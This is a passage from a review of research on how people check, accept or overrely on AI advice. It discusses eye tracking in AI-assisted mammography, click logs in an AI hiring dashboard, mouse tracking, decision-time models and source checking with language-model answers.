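A better test is whether AI increases search errors specifically. Based on the sensitivity figures, the radiologists missed cancers in 165 of 900 readings without AI and 115 with it. The rates of search, recognition and decision errors did not differ reliably with and without AI. These results give no sign that narrower search caused misses, but the AI was right about most of these women. The risk is that radiologists miss cancers the AI leaves unmarked, and an average over all the cancers could hide this.

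Gommers said in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and let them move on faster, while high scores prompted a second look. A low score saves time when it is right, but if the AI has missed a cancer, the score discourages the search that might find it.

### When the AI misses the cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) chose cases in which the AI was often wrong. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 women who had it and marked something suspicious in 14 of the 20 who did not.

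The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers to between five and six. This is a large effect in experienced professionals. They had little experience of using AI, so a missing mark affected them without a long run of correct marks beforehand.

Readers' gaze changed far less. On these cancer cases, they made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without it, or about 13 instead of 14 over half a minute. People usually make two or three fixations a second, so the researchers probably counted only some of them, such as longer ones or those in certain areas. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area, and so missed cancers. That is possible, but an average rate doesn't show whether the missing fixations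 would have landed on the cancer. Readers may instead have looked at the cancer as before and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. To tell which happened, researchers would have to compare gaze at the cancer between readings that caught it and readings that missed it.

The false marks did not mislead the readers in the same way. For women without cancer whose mammograms the AI marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, and fixations became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* may help explain this. One healthy woman's mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The study counted the marks as false alarms, but their low scores may have reassured the readers.

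Readers with AI therefore recalled fewer of the women whose cancer it had missed and fewer of those it had wrongly marked. A general reluctance to recall women in the second round could explain both changes. Everyone read the cases without AI first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of a second reading. But Hall also reports that fixation behaviour did not change when the AI was right, which makes a simple effect of repetition less likely.

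How much the drop matters in practice depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. If it misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those falls by 32 points, readers detect about three fewer of every 100 cancers. The AI can make up for this by raising their sensitivity for the other 90 by about four points. If it missed 35%, as in this test set, it would have to raise sensitivity for the rest by 17 points. The same change in how readers treat unmarked areas could therefore save lives if the AI misses few cancers but lead to more deaths if it misses many.

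### Differences between readers

Average results can also hide large differences between readers. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes drawn around suspected nodules. CAD, or computer-aided detection, is an older name for this kind of aid. The researchers placed the boxes themselves so that some would be wrong.

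The accuracy figures in the 2025 version of the paper imply that the aid left 12 nodules or masses unmarked. One radiologist found eight of these without the aid's boxes but only two with them. The other two did slightly better with the boxes, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. The radiologist whose count fell had agreed with the aid in 95% of all cases, compared with 71% and 77% for the others, and was also the most accurate when the boxes were right, finding 99% of the correctly marked nodules. Following the aid helped this radiologist find marked nodules but miss many of the unmarked ones, though three people are too few to support a general rule.

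### AI-assisted reports, explanations and pathology

AI can also help write the radiologist's report, which the radiologist must then compare with the image. Khoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eyes of eight radiologists and medical students, who each read 35 bedside chest X-rays per session. The readers wrote free text or filled in a structured report, with or without AI assistance. The AI alone outperformed the readers it assisted, so they must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Khoobi and colleagues suggest that future studies measure how soon a reader first fixates on a finding and record brief, uncommitted glances, which could help separate search errors from recognition errors.

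Gaze on the AI's explanations is even harder to interpret, because a doctor may look at an explanation for a long time if they find it persuasive, confusing or wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* tested physicians with safe and unsafe AI recommendations and found no correlation between how often they fixated on an explanation and how they rated it.

Pathologists face a similar problem when AI marks suspected cancer on a microscope slide of tissue. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, which tested an AI for prostate biopsies without pathologists using it, calls automation bias an important but "incompletely characterised" risk in this work. *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope* proposes using records of how pathologists move around a slide to measure how AI changes their search.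 Like click logs, these records could at least show which regions a pathologist never checked.

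## Information boards, click logs and mouse tracks in AI-advised choices

A set of job applications is much easier to divide into separate items than a mammogram, so researchers can hide each fact about each applicant and record when someone uncovers it. Psychologists have long studied ordinary choices this way, and similar logs now exist for choices people make with AI advice.

### The information board

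An information board is a table with a row for each option and a column for each attribute. Each cell stays covered until the participant clicks on it or moves the cursor over it, and the software records the order, number and duration of the openings. MouselabWEB is a common program for this. According to a comparison of research tools by Decision Science News, it is free and can test several people at once, whereas eye tracking needs commercial equipment and tests one person at a time.

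Suppose an aid recommends Anna for a job, and a recruiter uses a board to decide whether to agree. The numbers give the order of the openings, with the duration of each in brackets:

| | Degree | Experience | Test score | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 (2 s) | 2 (2 s), 8 (4 s) | 3 (1 s) | 4 (2 s) |
| Ben | | 6 (3 s) | | 5 (1 s) |
| Clara | | 7 (3 s) | | |

The recruiter opened seven of the 12 cells, or 58%, and opened one of them twice. The eight openings lasted 18 seconds in total, an average of 2.25 seconds each. Researchers also describe the direction of search. Of the recruiter's seven moves between cells, four stayed with the same applicant and three stayed with the same attribute. A common index compares the two:

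$$\text{search index} = \frac{\text{moves within an option} - \text{moves within an attribute}}{\text{moves within an option} + \text{moves within an attribute}}$$

The score runs from 1, for someone who reads about one applicant at a time, to −1, for someone who compares all the applicants on one attribute at a time. The recruiter scores 1/7, or about 0.14.

None of these figures shows whether the recruiter could have caught an error. If the aid ranked Ben too low because it failed to recognise his degree, the recruiter could have discovered this only by opening the cell for Ben's degree, which stayed covered. AVIS avoids this problem by counting only the readings needed for the check. Five of the recruiter's eight openings were also for Anna's cells, and the recruiter may have been looking either for a flaw in the recommendation or for reasons to accept it.

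### Choosing applicants with an AI dashboard

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) used a dashboard that works much like an information board, except that each click opens a page instead of a single cell. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as personnel managers. They chose five of ten applicants to head a marketing department, then five of another ten to manage a psychosocial facility, with up to ten minutes for each task.

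The dashboard's first page rated all ten applicants. Clicking on an applicant opened a background page, which linked to detail pages on education, abilities and personality, and to a transcript of a chatbot interviewing the applicant about their personality. In each task the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only on the background and detail pages.

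Kupfer and colleagues recorded the time, clicks and number of pages visited at each level as indicators of verification intensity. They scored decision quality as the number of the five better-suited applicants that each participant chose. These are the correlations between the two, with the first task before the slash and the second after it:

| | Time | Clicks | Pages visited |
|---|---|---|---|
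| Background pages | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| Detail pages | 0.43 / 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.28 | 0.49 / 0.34 |
| Chatbot transcripts | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.22 |

People who checked more chose better applicants, and the link was stronger for the pages that could expose the errors than for the transcripts, as we would expect if checking helped. But more motivated participants may have both opened more pages and thought harder about what they read. The three indicators are also largely redundant, since anyone who opens more pages clicks more and usually takes longer.

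Participants also received one of three randomly assigned instructions, meant to change how much they checked. A control group received only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third read that data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

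The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, the warned group visited an average of 15.2 detail pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. In the second task, the only reliable differences were in the use of the chatbot transcripts, on which the warned group spent 32 seconds and the control group 15. The dashboard's errors could not be found from those transcripts, so some of the extra checking was misdirected.

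The warned group did not choose significantly better applicants. They picked 4.39 of the right five in both tasks, against 4.10 and 4.46 in the control group. The experiment was too small to show that extra checking doesn't help. If the correlation for detail pages in the first task were entirely causal, seven more pages would add only about a quarter of an applicant to the score. The difference between the groups was close to that in the first task, at 0.29, but slightly negative in the second. With about 30 people in each group and average scores above four out of five, an effect of this size would be easy to miss.

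Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly, but two of the four questions in that rating were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked. Their higher self-ratings may therefore partly reflect the extra checking.

The instruction about responsibility did not reliably change checking or decisions, although participants who received it reported feeling more responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had found that people who expected to answer for their performance made fewer errors. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in a laboratory may expect to be evaluated whatever the instructions say, in which case a reminder would have little effect.

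The experiment crossed these instructions with two designs of the first page. One gave each applicant a single percentage for suitability, and the other gave separate five-point ratings for education, abilities and personality. Participants with the single percentage spent much less time on that page (106 seconds against 181 in the first task), perhaps because they had less to read, but they checked the other pages about as much and chose equally well. A researcher who recorded only time on the first page could have mistaken the shorter time for less careful checking.

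### Why people open an explanation

Many AI aids offer an explanation or a confidence figure with their advice, and researchers can hide this extra information until the user asks for it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people online to judge whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI's verdict was right for 92.5% of the pairs.

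In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict only on request in half the trials. They asked for it on 26.5% of those trials and followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. In another, 77 people always saw the verdict, but on half the trials they had to press a key to see the AI's similarity score for the two faces. They opened the score on 12.0% of trials when the verdict was right and 19.9% when it was wrong.

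People were therefore somewhat more likely to look further when the AI had made a mistake. But an opened score is only a weak sign that the AI is wrong. In 1,000 such trials, the AI would be right about 925 times and wrong about 75 times. Participants would open the score in about 111 of the trials where it was right and 15 of those where it was wrong. Only 12% of the openings would therefore occur when the AI was wrong, and participants would leave the score unopened for 60 of the 75 wrong verdicts.

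Participants who opened the score agreed with the AI less often, which made them significantly less accurate when the verdict was right. They were somewhat more accurate on average when it was wrong, but there were too few wrong verdicts to be confident of this. The same score did not reduce agreement when it appeared automatically, so the number itself probably did not change their minds. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people asked for the verdict when they were undecided and for the score when they already doubted the verdict.

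Kokje and colleagues describe an object-classification experiment by Papenkordt in which people who asked for an explanation followed the AI more. They rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice just as often. They may have used the explanations to confirm the advice, or the explanations may have persuaded them.

Researchers can use a log of openings to help distinguish testing from confirming if they separate the trials by whether the advice was right. People who open an explanation and use it successfully as a test should reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. If people who open explanations follow both kinds more, or both kinds less, opening is associated with a general change in willingness to accept the AI's advice, not with a better ability to spot its errors. Neither experiment clearly shows successful testing.

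Part of the problem is that participants in Kokje and colleagues' study opened the AI's similarity score, which came from the same calculation as its advice. The AI called a pair a match when the score was above 60%, so the score could reveal a close call but never contradict the verdict. The raw data were the two photographs, which participants could see throughout, so the log of openings left out the most important part of the checking.

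An explanation is more useful when people can compare it with something independent. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could click to read the evidence on the same screen as the claim, the AI's verdict and its explanation. With a language model's sources, people often have to follow a link. When participants had this evidence, they could evaluate the AI's output successfully whichever type of explanation they received. A mismatch between the explanation and the evidence prompted them to look at the verdict more critically, even if the explanation and the verdict agreed.

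*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tests the hypothesis that people who use an AI's explanations more also report relying on the AI more. People who use evidence more might rely on the AI less, since they can judge the claim without it. Researchers should therefore record use of explanations and use of evidence separately, because a combined measure could hide both relationships.

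### Mouse tracks as a record of conflict

Click logs show what people opened but not whether they hesitated over the decision. Some researchers try to detect hesitation from mouse movements. *Movement tracking of psychological processes* (Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup. The participant clicks a start button at the bottom centre of the screen, some information appears, and the participant moves the cursor to one of two answers in the top corners. The software records the cursor's position many times a second.

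The idea is that an attractive alternative pulls the hand towards it on the way to the chosen answer. To measure this pull, researchers draw a straight line from the start of the movement to its end. If the start is at (0, 0) and the end is at $(X, Y)$, the distance of any point $(x, y)$ on the path from that line is

$$d = \frac{|Xy - Yx|}{\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2}}$$

Distances count as positive on the side of the unchosen answer and negative on the other side. The maximum deviation is the largest of these distances, with its sign. The area under the curve is the area between the path and the line.

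Suppose the "accept" button is 600 pixels to the left of the start and 800 pixels above it, with "reject" in the opposite corner. Someone moves the cursor straight up for 500 pixels, then directly to "accept". The maximum deviation is 600 × 500 / 1,000, or 300 pixels, and the area is 150,000 square pixels. Both measures are zero for someone who moves directly from the start to "accept".

Wulff and colleagues illustrate mouse tracking with 60 people who sorted animals into categories. Their mouse paths bent further towards the wrong answer for atypical animals, such as a whale that they had to classify as a mammal, than for typical ones. This fits the view that curvature reflects conflict between the answers. But some people move almost all the way to one answer and then turn sharply to the other, so a moderate average curvature can come from slight hesitation on every trial or from a few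 complete changes of mind. A difficult decision may also produce a straight path if people make up their minds before moving.

*Using mouse cursor tracking to investigate online cognition* describes inferring conflict from a curved cursor path as a reverse inference, meaning that researchers work back from a behaviour to a mental state that might have caused it. The curve may come from conflict but does not prove it.

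Mouse tracking could help show whether people who accept an aid's wrong advice after opening a contradictory reading failed to take it in, or noticed the contradiction and discounted it. AutoCAMS left this question partly open. People who didn't take in the reading should move the cursor straight to "accept", while those who discounted it should drift towards "reject" on the way. Researchers would have to keep the error trials, which matter most when an aid gives wrong advice but which mouse-tracking studies often discard. The analyses in *Disentangling decision errors from action execution in mouse-tracking studies*, for example, leave them out.

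Few studies have applied mouse tracking to AI advice. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (Dechant, Poeller and colleagues, 2023), 146 people decided whether tweets were offensive, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 90% of the time in one round and 60% in the other. After each decision, participants rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own answer. Neither rating predicted the mouse path's maximum deviation from a straight line or the area between the path and that line.

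This result is discouraging, but the study isn't a strong test of whether curvature is a sign of conflict. Participants read each tweet before they pressed the start button, so many may have made up their minds before the advice appeared. Dechant and colleagues also calculated the area from absolute distances, so a bend away from the unchosen answer counted the same as a bend towards it. They related the paths to trust and confidence but didn't compare trials on which people accepted right advice with trials on which they accepted wrong advice.

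Wohlschlegel, Jaki and colleagues (2026), in *I Drift Away Therefore I Am In Decisional Conflict*, compared advice from humans and algorithms in a laboratory experiment with 50 people and 900 decisions. Participants' paths diverged more and their responses came later when they relied on human advice than when they relied on algorithmic advice. Wohlschlegel and colleagues interpret the larger divergence as a sign that people revised their beliefs more. On that reading, people may reconsider less when they follow an algorithm than when they follow a human adviser. But this comparison doesn't show whether a straighter path is associated with missing the algorithm's errors. So neither experiment establishes that curvature can distinguish people who accept wrong advice from those who accept right advice.

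In Dechant and colleagues' experiment, simpler measures did better than curvature. People who trusted the AI more decided faster, moved the mouse faster on average and took shorter paths. However, people who were more confident in their own answers did the same, so a quick decision could reflect trust in the AI or certainty about the tweet. Even with age, gender and the AI's accuracy included, the statistical models explained only 3% of the variation in decision time and 8% of the variation in average mouse speed.

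## Time taken before accepting advice

Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret, whether it is short or long. Suppose three doctors each accept an AI's reading of an X-ray after four seconds. The first did not look at the image, the second saw an obvious break, and the third, who has read thousands of X-rays, properly checked a difficult one. Only the first doctor skipped the check, but the recorded time is the same for all three.

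Researchers can learn more by timing each phase of a decision separately, or by analysing times together with errors.

### Before, during and after the advice

When a case and the advice about it appear together, the total time may include judging the case, reading the advice and deciding what to do about it, with no way to separate them. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on AI in clinical imaging, compared this arrangement with a two-step one in which participants gave an initial diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The two-step version lets researchers time the first judgement on its own, though committing to an answer may also change how people treat the advice.

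Time taken before and after seeing advice can relate differently to the final decision. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated a belief, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise the belief with a slider. The time they spent on the first belief did not predict whether they would revise it, but the time they spent after seeing the advice did, and longer times went with larger revisions. Part of this link arises because moving the slider takes time, and the paper warns against a causal reading. Still, the result suggests that a long pause does not necessarily mean resistance to the advice. If the advice is wrong, a person may spend that pause giving up a correct belief.

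Reading time is harder to isolate with a language model, whose answer often appears word by word. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) measured time from when the whole explanation was on the screen. This excludes the wait for the text, but also any reading and thinking people did while it appeared, so someone who decided halfway through would have a very short recorded time. Responses were much slower with the most extreme persuasive explanations, and times in the persuasive conditions varied widely. Overall accuracy did not differ between the types of explanation, so the slower responses did not bring better decisions.

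The model's own delay can also affect reliance. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes earlier findings that people judge slow predictions from algorithms as less accurate and rely on them less, but rate a poem or painting more highly when told that it took longer to make. If a researcher counts the model's delay as part of the person's decision time, a slow model could make it look as though longer thought had reduced reliance.

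### Starting point, rate and threshold

Evidence-accumulation models describe how a decision unfolds over time. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, review their use in tasks such as air traffic control and driving. In these models, evidence for an answer builds up from a starting point until it reaches a threshold, and the person then responds. A starting point closer to one answer represents a lean towards it before the person has considered the case. The rate depends on how clear the case is and how much attention the person gives it, and the threshold represents caution. Without noise, the decision takes

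$$T = \frac{b - z}{v} + t_0$$

where $b$ is the threshold, $z$ the starting point, $v$ the rate, and $t_0$ the time needed to take in the display and press a key.

Suppose the threshold is 1.0, evidence builds up at 0.5 a second, and $t_0$ is small enough to ignore. Someone who starts from zero decides in 2 seconds. Three different changes could each shorten this to 1.2 seconds. An aid's advice could make the person lean towards accepting it, which moves the starting point to 0.4. Stronger evidence could raise the rate to 0.83 a second. The person could also become less cautious and lower the threshold to 0.6.

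Error rates help to separate these cases. In the diffusion decision model, evidence for one answer counts equally against the other, and random noise pushes the total up and down. If we put thresholds at 1 and −1 and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1 after one second, the model gives these shares of correct answers:

| Effect of having the aid | When the aid is right | When the aid is wrong |
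|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Start moves 0.4 towards the advised answer | 87% | 52% |
| Advice adds 0.33 a second towards the advised answer | 84% | 58% |
| Both thresholds move to 0.6 from the start | 65% | 65% |

Lower caution reduces accuracy whether the aid is right or wrong. The other two effects increase accuracy when the aid is right and reduce it when the aid is wrong, and their error rates are too similar to distinguish the two effects easily.

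The full distribution of times is more useful here. In a hard case, where evidence builds at only 0.25 a second, an unaided decision takes 4 seconds if we again ignore noise. The head start cuts this to 2.4 seconds, and the added evidence cuts it to 1.7. In an easy case, where the rate is 1.0, the head start cuts the time from 1 second to 0.6, and the added evidence cuts it only to 0.75. The head start therefore shortens the fastest decisions more than added evidence does, while added evidence mostly shortens the slow ones.

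According to *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, a starting point biased towards the correct answer makes errors slower on average than correct responses, and a bias towards the wrong answer makes them faster. People who lean towards a wrong recommendation should therefore accept it faster than they reject it. If people have no lean and evidence accumulates at a fixed rate, the basic model predicts the same average time for both responses. But *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* shows that pooling trials with different rates makes errors slower on average. Researchers should therefore analyse right and wrong advice separately.

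*Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of road users' decisions, warns that the parameters of these models can trade off against each other. It adds that a better fit when the starting point is free to vary does not prove that a person leaned toward one choice beforehand. A bias can also change the rate at which evidence accumulates, as *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* found in a detection task. A higher rate does not show that the person checked anything, because the advice itself may be the added evidence.

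The models also work best for short decisions. Boag and colleagues report good fits for tasks with average times of 2 to 10 seconds, but caution that longer decisions may involve several stages. An AutoCAMS check, in which students opened one reading after another for 20 seconds or more, probably involves several stages.

### What advice does to the evidence

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people each judge 2,400 pairs of aircraft. Participants had eight seconds to decide whether the two aircraft would come too close. In half the trials, an aid gave advice that was right 90% of the time, about as often as participants were on their own. Participants lost much more of their bonus for accepting wrong advice than for rejecting right advice.

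| | Accuracy with aid | Accuracy on matched trials without aid | Time with aid | Time on matched trials without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

The times are averages for correct responses only. People who correctly followed the aid were no faster than people working without it, so they do not seem to have accepted its advice immediately. Those who correctly rejected its advice took almost half a second longer than they would have taken without it.

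Strickland and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for "conflict" and "non-conflict" builds up separately, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the answer. Advice could speed up the build-up of evidence for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow it down for the opposite answer (inhibition). They found both effects, but inhibition was much stronger. The aid had little effect on thresholds, and they found no support for a version of the model in which advice gave one answer a head start.

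Inhibition can produce both slower rejections of wrong advice and more errors. Suppose evidence for the right answer builds at 0.6 a second and evidence for the wrong one at 0.4, and a person chooses whichever answer reaches a threshold of 1 first. Without advice, they choose the right answer after 1.67 seconds. Wrong advice slows the evidence for the right answer to 0.45 a second, so they still choose it, but after 2.22 seconds. On another trial, evidence for the wrong answer happens to build at 0.5 a second. They would still have chosen the right answer without advice, but with the wrong advice they choose the wrong answer after 2 seconds.

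On this account, people can miss an aid's error even when they examine the raw data, because the advice has weakened the evidence against it. This is inferred from choices and decision times, however, and nobody recorded where the participants looked. The heavy penalty for accepting wrong advice may also have encouraged them to keep examining the aircraft. Even so, the people whose accuracy rose most with correct advice also tended to be those whose accuracy fell most with wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79).

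People may use an aid differently when it is more reliable. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in the same kind of task. With the less reliable aid, participants mostly used the advice to check their own judgement. With the more reliable one, they counted the advice directly as evidence for the recommended answer, and the more they trusted it, the more they did this. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, describe this direct use of advice as excitation, and say people shift towards it once the aid is more reliable than they are. Strong enough excitation could lead a person to accept the advice before considering the case at all. A fast acceptance is therefore better evidence of a skipped check with a very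 reliable aid than with a less reliable one.

A slow response can also have more than one cause. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked people to look for fractures in X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human. People took longer when they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than a human, even an expert radiologist. In the model, this delay came from higher thresholds, with no difference in rates or prior preferences. People were more cautious about the algorithm but did not treat its advice as weaker evidence. Wohlschlegel and colleagues had found that people responded more slowly when they relied on human advice, so the source of advice does not affect speed in a consistent direction.

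### Deciding under time pressure

Every experiment in Boag and colleagues' review that increased time pressure found that people lowered their thresholds. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through sets of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20%. Overreliance was the share of these second-best and wrong recommendations that people accepted.

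In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw a countdown for the whole session and another that recommended at most 60 seconds per puzzle. Some participants saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, and others only after giving their own answer:

| | Accuracy, no timer / timer | Time per puzzle, no timer / timer | Overreliance, no timer / timer |
|---|---|---|---|
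| No AI | 66% / 51% | 86 s / 44 s | |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% / 74% | 76 s / 41 s | 41% / 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% / 76% | 79 s / 55 s | 36% / 44% |

When advice came with the puzzle, time pressure significantly increased overreliance, but accuracy barely changed and people worked almost twice as fast. With half a point for a second-best medicine, as in the accuracy score, these averages imply about 22 points in 20 minutes with the timer and 12 without it. Accepting more advice and checking less would have helped someone who wanted to treat as many patients as possible, but it would be a bad strategy if a single wrong medicine could kill.

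Timers can also speed up later decisions made without them. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and those who had already done a timed block stayed fast in the untimed ones. A short decision time may therefore be a habit from earlier work and have little to do with the current case.

Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants into two equal groups by how much they overrelied. The group that overrelied more answered faster on average. The split was fairly stable, since overreliance in the first half of a session predicted overreliance in the second. The researchers did not test whether speed in the first half also predicted later overreliance.

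People who overrelied less were also more accurate than both the AI alone and people without it, while overreliers generally were not. This is partly true by definition, because rejecting bad advice raises accuracy, but the pattern largely held when the researchers used the first half to form the groups and the second half to measure accuracy. Under time pressure, overreliers solved 55% of hard puzzles when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first, which took them longer. The others did about equally well either way, so answering first mostly just slowed them down.

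*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar effect in AI-assisted pathology, where time pressure increased the influence of the AI's advice on people's final judgements. Low-quality advice had less influence, but people did not disregard it completely.

### Making people wait

If people accept wrong advice because they decide too quickly, giving them more time should help. Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this with 47 people who predicted whether students would pass a class. They first practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then saw each student's details and the AI's prediction for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and could not move on sooner. For eight students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction.

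Participants rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Their disagreement with the other predictions stayed at about 10%, so the extra time did not just make them more likely to disagree with predictions in general. But 10 seconds was close to the minimum the task required, so the result may show the harm of a tight limit more than the benefit of an enforced pause.

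A follow-up with 479 people was less encouraging. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another had the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. These are the shares of correct answers when the AI was wrong and had low confidence:

| Group | Time for these cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 17.5 s | 36.4% |
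| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 s | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence shown | 25 s | 43.8% |

An extra 7.5 seconds made almost no difference on its own. People did significantly better when they also saw the AI's confidence, but every group that saw this label also had the longer time, so the experiment can't show whether the label would have worked without the extra time. The groups in the first and third rows both had 25 seconds, but those who saw the AI's wrong prediction were right far less often, so lack of time can't explain the difference.

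People can be more likely to accept an AI's advice when they have more time after seeing it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found this in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, where people answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The effect of changing the time people had before seeing the suggestion depended on the task.

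These results conflict less than they seem to, because people who are short of time may stay with whatever answer they already have. Participants in the study by Cao and colleagues already had their own answer, whereas those in the study by Rastogi and colleagues saw the AI's answer from the start. A delay before the advice and a delay after it could therefore have opposite effects on how many wrong recommendations people accept.

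A slower procedure may also change decisions without making them more accurate overall. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people examine hypotheses. People took 28.9 seconds per decision when they received recommendations and 48.5 seconds when they examined hypotheses, but accuracy did not differ significantly. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to give a positive answer than a control group did, while those who examined hypotheses showed no reliable shift.

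## Opening sources and searching when a language model answers

A language model's answer often comes with links, and the reader can also search the web. Researchers can log which links readers open and what they search for, much as the Berlin laboratory logged clicks on hidden readings. These logs are harder to interpret than AVIS, because there is usually no list of the pages a reader would need to check the answer, and the linked pages may not settle the question.

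### Fewer checks without more errors

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people in the United States, none of whom worked in medicine, to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. Each question came with a language model's answer, some links and a built-in Google search panel. Four of the model's eight answers were wrong.

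Everyone read the same answers, and every group except the baseline also saw an estimate of the model's uncertainty. One group saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A second saw a diagram of the argument with a percentage for each reasoning step. A third saw red shading on the words that the model had generated with low probability.

People who saw the diagram checked less. Link clicking was 31.8% in their group and 55.7% in the baseline group, and searching was 24.7% and 34.2%. Some people explained that the AI had already summarised the key information. Yet they accepted wrong answers about as often as the baseline group did:

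| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% |

One reason may be that people who saw the diagram mostly skipped searches they did not need. They searched to check 33.9% of the wrong answers but only 15.7% of the right ones. The baseline group's search rate did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers. Many searches may also have helped little. One participant reported checking carefully through web search and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

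The shaded words had a different effect. They raised overall agreement significantly, with no reliable change in link clicking or searching. People accepted about six percentage points more of the right answers and six more of the wrong ones. If the model is right for a share $q$ of questions, and people accept a share $A_r$ of its right answers and $A_w$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = qA_r + (1-q)(1-A_w)$$

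The gain and the loss cancel out because half the answers are wrong. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 84% with the shading and 79% without it. Relying on the model more would then improve their decisions, even though they checked its answers no more than before.

Researchers would therefore have worried about the diagram if they had logged only checking, and about the shading if they had recorded only agreement. Neither accuracy nor the time people took differed reliably between any of the groups. People who saw the diagram may have studied it during the time they would otherwise have spent opening links and searching.

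Some of the paper's figures conflict, so it is uncertain how much checking changed. The paper treats link clicking as a yes-or-no measure, but one interval, apparently for link clicks, extends above 100%, so the figures may be average clicks per question. It also gives the diagram group link-click rates of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, both too low to average 31.8%. For searching, it reports an odds ratio of 0.81, but the two search percentages imply roughly 0.63.

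### What opening a source adds

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether people had any sources to open. They gave 308 people online eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly, so the wrong answers were often the more plausible ones. A fictional AI called Theta was right half the time. Its replies included an explanation, three links, both or neither:

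| Reply | Agreed, AI right / wrong | Opened a source, AI right / wrong | Minutes, AI right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% / 78.2% | | 1.05 / 0.89 |
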